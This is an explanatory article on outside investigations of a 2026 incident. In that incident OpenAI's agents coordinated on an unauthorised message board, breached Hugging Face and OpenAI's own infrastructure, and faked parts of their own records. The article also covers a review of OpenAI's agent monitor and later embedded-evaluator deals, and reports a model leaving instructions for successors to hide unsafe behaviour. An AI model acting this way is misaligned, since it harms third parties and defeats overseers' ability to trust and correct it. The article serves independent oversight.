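OpenAI twice let outside researchers onto its premises in summer 2026 to study evidence that only it held. The researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In one exercise they reconstructed an attack by OpenAI's agents, and in the other they tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The public learned far more from the first exercise than from the second. The two had different terms, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a monitoring system still in use is a more sensitive subject than an attack that is over.

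### The attack and the agreed questions

In July, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking abilities with the usual safeguards reduced. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to work together, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

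Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. In an update the same day, OpenAI (2026) said the two groups would publish the terms and scope of their work.

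METR had just published its view of what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and examine the most serious ones for the motives behind them and how training produced those motives. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover the role of training, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether the planned repairs were adequate.

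OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July onwards. OpenAI said that a model first gained administrator access to a piece of shared infrastructure on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These limits make sense for a study of that attack, but they exclude some of the events that matter most for judging OpenAI. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report from the company's own account that models had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team had noticed. The agents also kept compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, argues in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that this later episode is probably more important for understanding how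 severe the incident was.

### Six days in the building

OpenAI planned one two-day visit. The investigators could read the logs only in its offices and could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the message board's full contents, late on the last day | Little with confidence, as they told OpenAI in their first draft |
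| 5–6 August | More time with the same material, and conversations about how OpenAI had selected it | Their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had | They had seen the great majority of the activity in scope |

A transcript here is the log of one agent's actions and written reasoning. The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

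METR followed its usual policy of taking no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material. The later section on evaluators' independence covers how such groups pay for their work.

The third visit changed both the findings and the investigators' confidence in them. During that visit, they first learned that agents had faked parts of their own records to make it look as if they had run different commands. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples they saw were small, obvious tests, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. Cotra told *The New York Times*, in an article The Indian Express also carried, that the team didn't understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until its last day on site.

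Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many of the transcripts contained millions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. If each contained only one million, a person who read 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 36 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

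The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

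GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR didn't catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked whether the team could have used another vendor's model or an open-weight one. OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor's servers. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem, and even a weaker model could have rechecked a sample.

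### The monitoring review

The second exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August, so it overlapped with the first. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. Both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, which METR and Redwood described as deep access.

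They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the exercise ended.

The evaluators assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, a period that includes the week of the attack. Their assessment produced only a summary, and the detailed public report on the attack left out safeguards, including the monitoring system.

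### Is the record complete?

A vendor that supplies evidence also selects it, and can leave things out without meaning to mislead. OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of vulnerabilities the agents had used. Such a search works well for events the company already knows about but can miss what nobody has thought to look for.

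The investigators estimated how much of the activity the transcripts covered by checking them against the message board. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find where in the transcripts an agent wrote each one. The share they could trace was their estimate.

In the first test, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. A result from so small a sample is compatible with a true share of traceable messages anywhere from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25%. It estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for matches the search had missed.

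For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to select transcripts. It supplied those from runs of this hacking test between 7 and 13 July that contained the name of the board's storage location and the prefix agents gave their messages. The investigators could see what such a rule would include and miss. They sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, matched six more to a likely author and failed with one. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. It estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the board's activity, because some had gaps.

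The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying the full set would take much longer to put together. It produced the larger set after a draft had stated that most of the activity was missing and OpenAI's own test had confirmed this. METR doesn't explain why OpenAI changed its mind. Still, a company has a stronger reason to act when a specific figure is about to be published than when it faces a general complaint about access.

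Even a good result on this test leaves several ways for evidence to go missing:

- Both records came from OpenAI. If an agent were missing from both, the test would not notice, although other agents' replies to it might give it away.
- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it, so they could have altered or deleted messages. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.
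- Some agents exchanged files through outside services and through Hugging Face itself. METR's searches suggested that this was a small part of the total.
- The test measures completeness only within the agreed scope. A collection can cover over 90% of one week and contain nothing from May.

Some evidence came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had published its own account of the intrusion, and the date it gives for cutting off the agents matches the transcripts. A victim's logs are among the few records in such a case that the vendor doesn't control, so investigators should routinely ask for them. Hugging Face's logs would not have helped investigate the damage inside OpenAI's own network, where OpenAI was the victim and also kept the records. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate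 its key findings. These advisers add a second opinion, but OpenAI chose them.

### Who checks a repair?

No outsider had confirmed the repairs in either case when the evaluators published. Customers can test a patch to ordinary software by installing it and repeating the attack. OpenAI's monitoring system runs inside the company, so outsiders can test a repair only by invitation. A proper check would mean repeating each attack on the patched system, trying variations on it, and confirming that the patch runs everywhere the old version did. The people who found the vulnerabilities could do the first two quickly, but for the third they would need a full list of where the system runs. OpenAI holds that list, so they would again have to ask whether it was complete.

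OpenAI has a stronger interest than anyone in catching its own misbehaving agents, but that is a fair argument against outside investigation only for routine bugs. The company had just as strong an interest in keeping its agents off the internet, yet a team saw them get there in May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI itself wrote, as Metz and Stone quote it, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its assurance about the monitoring patches covers only production safeguards, so other vulnerabilities may have remained.

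OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while the evaluators were studying it. When the public summary appeared in October, some findings may have described parts that no longer existed, and the newer parts may have had vulnerabilities that nobody outside OpenAI had looked for. Retesting the old findings would have shown only whether those vulnerabilities had been fixed.

A retest need not take long. The three visits in the Hugging Face case show that OpenAI could readmit the same people within days when it wanted to. If a retest is impossible, the published report could at least mark which fixes the evaluators retested and which the vendor only reported. METR and Redwood did this in general terms when they said they had not verified the fixes.

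### What readers can infer from a report with cuts

OpenAI held a *redaction right* in both exercises, meaning that it could have material removed from the evaluators' reports before publication. In the Hugging Face case the right covered anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR lists several cuts that OpenAI made to protect intellectual property:

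- The private report had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.
- OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model.
- It also removed details of how often the agents' software environments crashed and restarted, and of how the investigators had estimated this. A caption warns that they may have rounded the numbers in a way they would not describe.

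The investigators also stated at the top of their report that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR used similar statements in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), where it explained that deciding what was relevant to its conclusions was a subjective judgement. Companies had removed some interesting supporting details from that report without any note in the text. Readers can therefore trust that, in the investigators' judgement, the cuts did not overturn the conclusions, but they cannot assume that every other detail survived.

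Readers could infer less from the monitoring review, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. As a hypothetical example, suppose evaluators have a 30% chance of finding a certain kind of serious flaw, and the vendor would cut such a finding from the report half the time. If the published report doesn't mention such a flaw, the chance that the evaluators found one is still about 18% (0.15 ÷ 0.85). If the evaluators must mark any serious cut, and the report contains neither the flaw nor a mark, the chance falls to almost zero. If the vendor would always cut such a finding without a mark, the chance remains 30%, the same as before reading the report.

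METR and Redwood did tell the public about this restriction, so readers at least know not to rely on silence. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI told Reuters in October that its standard practice lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions, so the monitoring review seems to have been an exception. According to TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by November OpenAI's terms with another evaluator, Apollo Research, allowed Apollo to explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

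OpenAI has serious reasons to want some control over outside investigations. Reuters reports, citing people familiar with the discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic worry that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. A working method for getting past a monitoring system may also need to stay secret, as with jailbreaks, but that is a stronger reason to withhold the method than to hide that something was withheld.

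Another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Details of how a company trains a model are commercially valuable, and they may also explain why the model's agents joined forces to attack somebody. OpenAI cut some of this context from METR's report. Yet in its own report, published the same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model to be unusually persistent and to work more collaboratively with other agents, as Metz and Stone describe. It is unclear whether any of this overlapped with the material OpenAI had cut. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not have used the disclosure to argue for keeping more of its own text.

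Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disagrees that intellectual property justifies such limits. She told *The New York Times* that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their secrets. Her comparison is a good argument for wider inspection, but less clearly for wider publication, because an inspector can examine a secret design without publishing it.

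### The evaluators' own restraint

A vendor can affect a report beyond the redactions it requests. In a footnote, the investigators disclosed that they knew while working that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but stood by their substantive claims.

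Few authors would have admitted this, and the admission makes the report more trustworthy in one respect. It also makes the report harder to interpret, because readers can see where text was redacted but not where the authors softened a sentence before anyone asked. The report still described how many agents had joined the attack, how little of the activity OpenAI's early data had covered, and which questions the company had put out of bounds. One LessWrong commenter therefore went too far in concluding that it could not be called independent in any sense because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning by the models, as the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* observes. Without the outside investigation, the public would have had much less direct evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

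The footnote affects how much weight to give the report's praise for OpenAI. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent and thanked the staff for being forthcoming during a busy period. They had good grounds for the praise. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, invited them back twice, let them use a model without the filters that had been blocking their analysis, and raised their speed limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. But the investigators hoped for more invitations, so the list of what OpenAI provided is better evidence than their compliments.

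To make their own restraint easier to judge later, evaluators could leave their first complete draft with a third party that both sides trust, and publish a hash of it, before the vendor gives any feedback. The draft would stay confidential, but a court or regulator that obtained it could use the hash to confirm that it was the original and then compare it with the published version.

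## Embedded evaluators: what was pledged and what was signed

The researchers who worked at OpenAI in summer 2026 stayed for days or weeks and had to negotiate access to much of what they saw. An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the vendor, usually for longer, with access to its internal systems and employees. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators in. By late November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms than its promise suggested, and Anthropic had named its first evaluator.

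### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower development of the most advanced models. Reuters quotes Amodei as saying they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems. Days after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI said the evaluators should also have "editorial independence".

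These phrases are ambiguous. Employees of the same company have very different access; a recruiter usually can't read the training logs that a safety researcher uses every day. "Editorial independence" could mean that the vendor cannot change an evaluator's conclusions, or that it cannot remove anything from the report.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, gave reasons for embedding evaluators. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final *checkpoint*, the saved copy of a model that the vendor is about to release. Such tests come too late to catch harm that a model might do while only the company is using it, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of itself or tampering with its successor's training. The tests also miss flaws in the company's procedures,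 such as monitors that don't cover every place where a model runs. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

Apollo had been preparing to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack supports its argument. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so tests of a finished product could not have caught the attack.

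### The five conditions

An open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks every leading AI vendor to embed evaluators and to meet at least five conditions:

1. The evaluator is independent and has full editorial control. The vendor doesn't own or govern it, the two have no other significant business together, and its pay doesn't depend on what it finds. It discloses possible conflicts of interest.
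2. The vendor embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. The evaluator can be open about its methods, findings, access and terms. It can talk to the vendor's board promptly and without a filter. It can publish its findings and evidence, and any redaction process must have a time limit and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
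4. The vendor doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings. The evaluator needs reasonable protection from lawsuits, and funding that it can rely on even after such a finding.
5. The evaluator gets the same access as the vendor's highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data. This includes the systems, data, tools and rooms that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

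The fifth condition defines "employee-like" by naming the employees to compare with. It requires access only to what those employees would use for the same job. The third condition allows for vendors' secrets, but limits the reasons for a cut and how long the process may take.

More than 100 people initially signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Reuters counted more than 200 by October. Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of the non-profit evaluator Transluce, signed in a personal capacity, as did a member of METR's policy staff. Evaluators have an interest in these terms because they benefit from generous access. But the letter also rules out other significant business between evaluators and the vendors they examine, and many signatories are academics.

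### The October negotiations

The companies' opening position in private differed considerably from the pledges. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies wanted to keep trade secrets from rivals. One of the people said they were discussing whether to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

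Both precautions would probably reduce leaks, but an engineer is unlikely to discuss a colleague's mistake candidly while a company observer listens. A ban on working at two labs would also burden a field that CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes as a handful of small groups. METR was investigating Anthropic's summer incidents in October, and OpenAI announced an agreement with METR in November. METR could send different people to each company if the ban applied to individuals. A ban on whole organisations would force it to choose one company, and fewer people could then compare the two from the inside.

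By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship.

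A new evaluator may well misunderstand an unfamiliar system, which is a good reason to let Anthropic comment on a report and point out errors for the evaluator to correct. But with a right of approval, Anthropic could block a report that contains no errors, which is hard to reconcile with publishing "without editorial control". This right also puts the tightest control on the evaluators least able to resist it, and gives firms hoping to earn the better terms a reason to write reports that Anthropic will like.

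OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information. The difference between approving and redacting depends on what counts as confidential. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, because the purpose of embedding is to see what outsiders can't. A vendor that can cut anything non-public can therefore object to most of a report. Redaction is still better for readers than approval, since the conclusions may be published without the evidence, and the evaluator may be free to say that something is missing.

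Unnamed people gave these accounts of the talks, and each company disputed part of them. But Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve new firms' reports. Reuters saw an existing contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, who signed the September letter and runs Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

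### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. Each evaluator has its own terms, which the table shows as of November. The table also shows, as of early October, Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

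| Evaluator | Duration | Access | Staff approval | Payment | Redaction | Results it may not publish | Who gets the unredacted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (OpenAI) | Four months | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to four agreed claims; employees whom OpenAI selects | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | What employees said, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Unknown |
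| Transluce (OpenAI) | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw written reasoning; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI reviews and approves embedded staff | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI may request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information | Results on internal-only models | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
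| METR (OpenAI) | Unknown | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Goodfire (OpenAI) | Unknown | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Faculty (Anthropic) | Unknown | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic; details unsettled | Unknown | Anthropic pays | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

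An "unknown" doesn't mean that the contract lacks the term or that the parties are hiding it. METR, for example, usually takes no payment from the companies it evaluates.

Four organisations, each examining a different subject, come fairly close to meeting the letter's second condition. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. A weak test can make every model that passes it look safe, so a flaw in these tests could affect many of OpenAI's other conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group can also run some of its own tests on the models.

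METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by TheZvi, says that METR will set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, reported by Mother Jones, that the agreed assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system, in which METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities over the summer.

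Goodfire's work is harder to classify. It specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. TheZvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public learns less from a service for the vendor's engineers than from an assessment written for outsiders.

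Less is settled at Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators are meant to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. This is closer to Altman's phrase than anything OpenAI has signed, but it is still an intention. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no settled standards for access, reporting and funding, and was discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs. It is unclear whether Faculty counts as a new firm whose reports Anthropic could approve. The next section covers how Accenture's other business with Anthropic bears on its independence.

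### Testing four claims

The Apollo agreement follows a design that Apollo Research had published six weeks earlier in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposed that the vendor make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one and publish the result. Apollo called its principles a minimal starting point.

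Apollo Research followed this on 1 October with four claims that it thought every *safety case* about scheming must make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's agreement is also built around four claims. They concern *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls that are supposed to keep it, or its successors, in line:

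- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI's own findings are a reason to check the first claim. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

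The claims differ in how hard they are to check. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but verifying it would take a nearly complete record of that use. METR needed three visits to get such a record for one week. The evidence for the other claims also depends on the claim about detectability, because if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, finding none in its tests or logs would be weak evidence that it hadn't tried.

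Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. If the report on incentives comes out first and relies on the models' written reasoning, its reassurance is provisional until readers know whether that reasoning can be trusted.

A specific claim is harder to evade than a general promise to be careful, but this design doesn't require anyone to look beyond the claims. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and certain models and evaluation periods, so a serious flaw in another model could go unexamined even if every claim held up. It also matters who writes the claims, because a vendor that wrote its own could choose easy ones. OpenAI's seem to have come largely from Apollo, which is reassuring, though the choice of models and dates will affect the result as much as the wording of the claims.

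### Results on internal-only models

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models, so its public report will draw only on assessments of released models. The full report goes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee.

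Suppose OpenAI's test for deception catches 90% of deceptive answers from released models but only 50% from a newer internal one. The public would see only the first figure, while the committee would see both and could ask OpenAI to improve the test or restrict the internal model. Customers and government agencies could not tell that the test was getting worse as the models improved. Transluce may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but a statement that the internal results were much worse would itself be a result about an internal-only model. It is unclear how close to such a statement Transluce could come.

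There are decent arguments for some restriction. Results on an unreleased model could show rivals what OpenAI is building and how far along it is. The model may also change before anyone reads the report. And without this clause, OpenAI might have refused to let Transluce test the internal model, and then even the committee would have learned nothing.

Delaying publication would meet most of these concerns. The agreement could let Transluce publish once OpenAI releases the model, or a year after the tests if the model is still unreleased. The letter's third condition asks for a time limit on redaction, but Transluce mentions no end date for this restriction and doesn't say what happens if OpenAI later releases the model. OpenAI has already allowed some publication of this kind. After the Hugging Face attack, it let METR and Redwood describe at length how an unreleased model had behaved.

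The clause matters because internal models are a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. Apollo argued in September that some of the most severe risks arise inside the company, often long before release. Outsiders can test a released model to some extent with an ordinary customer account, but only someone inside the company can test an internal one. Transluce can tell the board about those internal tests, but not the public.

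Giving the committee an unredacted report meets the letter's request for direct access to the vendor's board. Transluce can also raise concerns directly with the committee, and can take disputes about access or redactions to both OpenAI's executives and the committee. This is a useful check on managers who want to keep bad news from the board. But the committee belongs to the organisation Transluce is assessing, so no outsider settles a disagreement between the two.

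### What employees tell the evaluators

Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off one of its monitors for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records and report any gap it found there, subject to redaction. It could also ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation of the engineer's account. If the records were unavailable and OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, but not what the engineer said.

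The rule has a reasonable purpose. An engineer can be mistaken, or can describe a system that has since changed, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. A formal attestation commits the company to the statement, so a false answer has worse consequences for it later. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there is a process for obtaining its statements about things evaluators learn informally.

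But the rule works badly for information that only people have. Apollo can check a log to confirm that a monitor broke, but it may have no way to confirm that a manager told the safety team to stop raising a problem, or that staff privately doubted a test they had approved. Written messages could sometimes settle such questions, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the evaluators has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo may therefore be unable to see the evidence most likely to confirm an employee's account independently, in which case it would have to depend on OpenAI's attestation.

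Asking for that attestation can also expose the source. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If only six approved people work on monitoring, and Apollo asks about a detail that two of them know, OpenAI can probably guess who mentioned it. Employees who aren't on the approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them.

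The letter asks for candid, direct one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. Apollo can speak directly with approved employees, but an employee with something awkward to report is less likely to be candid when the company has chosen who speaks and may later hear a version of what was said. OpenAI had dismissed three people in the autumn, and two of them told CNBC they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputed. (A later section covers their case.)

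Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a log only if it knows or suspects that the log exists, and one remark from an engineer may point it to the right one. Even with the attestation rule, Apollo could use that remark to look for evidence it can publish. Limiting whom Apollo may talk to therefore probably does more damage than limiting what it may quote.

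### The right to report what the vendor refused

Both agreements let the evaluators describe the limits of their evaluations. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says it will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of disclosure *meta-transparency* and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo is allowed to explain which questions it couldn't assess, and how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

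This is better than the terms of OpenAI's summer monitoring review, under which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what had been cut. A reader of Apollo's report should at least learn that some of the evidence for a conclusion was removed. The right also gives a vendor a reason not to refuse, since each refusal may be published. If other companies accept similar terms, readers could compare how often, and on which subjects, each one refuses.

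A vendor's refusal to share a record is only moderate evidence that the record would damage the vendor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of the records an evaluator requests would be damaging. The vendor refuses 60% of requests for damaging records and 20% of requests for harmless ones, because some harmless records contain real secrets or take too long to collect. Out of 100 requests, it refuses six for damaging records and 18 for harmless ones. A refusal therefore raises the chance that a record is damaging from 10% to 25%.

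A pattern of refusals may be more informative. If OpenAI granted nearly everything but refused several requests about one training run, readers would reasonably wonder about that run. It would help if the evaluator could also report the reason for each refusal. Apollo's agreement lists the acceptable reasons as technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property, and rules out withholding data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would have trouble enforcing that rule because it cannot see the withheld data, and embarrassing documents often contain something proprietary too.

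The right to report refusals has some further gaps:

- It covers only what the evaluator asked for. A vendor doesn't have to refuse a request for a system that the evaluator has never heard of.
- Describing a request can reveal something confidential. "We asked for the records of the incident on 4 October" tells the public that there was an incident, and OpenAI could argue that this is non-public information it may redact. Transluce might then have to describe the request so vaguely that readers learn little.
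- Evaluators may ask for less in order to stay on good terms. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't finalised the details. A group in that position might hesitate to publish a long list of refusals, and requests that it decided not to make would not appear on the list.

Evaluators could reduce the last problem by writing down their requirements before the work starts and publishing them with the report. Apollo's four claims and METR's October proposal partly do this already. Readers can compare what METR asked to study with what OpenAI agreed to, even if METR never complains about the difference.

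### Is this employee-level access?

OpenAI's agreements don't give evaluators what Altman promised in September. Transluce said in its announcement that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", although it will see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had. This is strong evidence because Transluce negotiated the terms and had reason to present them favourably.

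Critics mostly object to evaluators' limited access to staff and their conversations. Von Arx pointed out that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. An employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would find the job very difficult. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators investigate and gives each of them different terms. It also notes METR's view that evaluators running independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally have access like that of "an employee studying similar questions", including training code and the company's simulation tools.

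Evaluators can reasonably have different terms, since studying a model's internal workings requires different things from reading transcripts. But the differences make it harder to tell whether an evaluator got less because its subject required less or because it negotiated less well. If OpenAI published a common set of minimum terms, readers could see where each agreement exceeded or fell short of them.

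Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing key safety claims. On this view, an evaluator who can test the right checkpoint doesn't need access to everything in the company. The open letter partly agrees, since it requests access only to systems relevant to the evaluation, so the disagreement is mainly about who decides what is relevant. A senior employee who traces a problem to another system can often open its logs without asking, whereas Transluce has to make a request, which OpenAI can decline.

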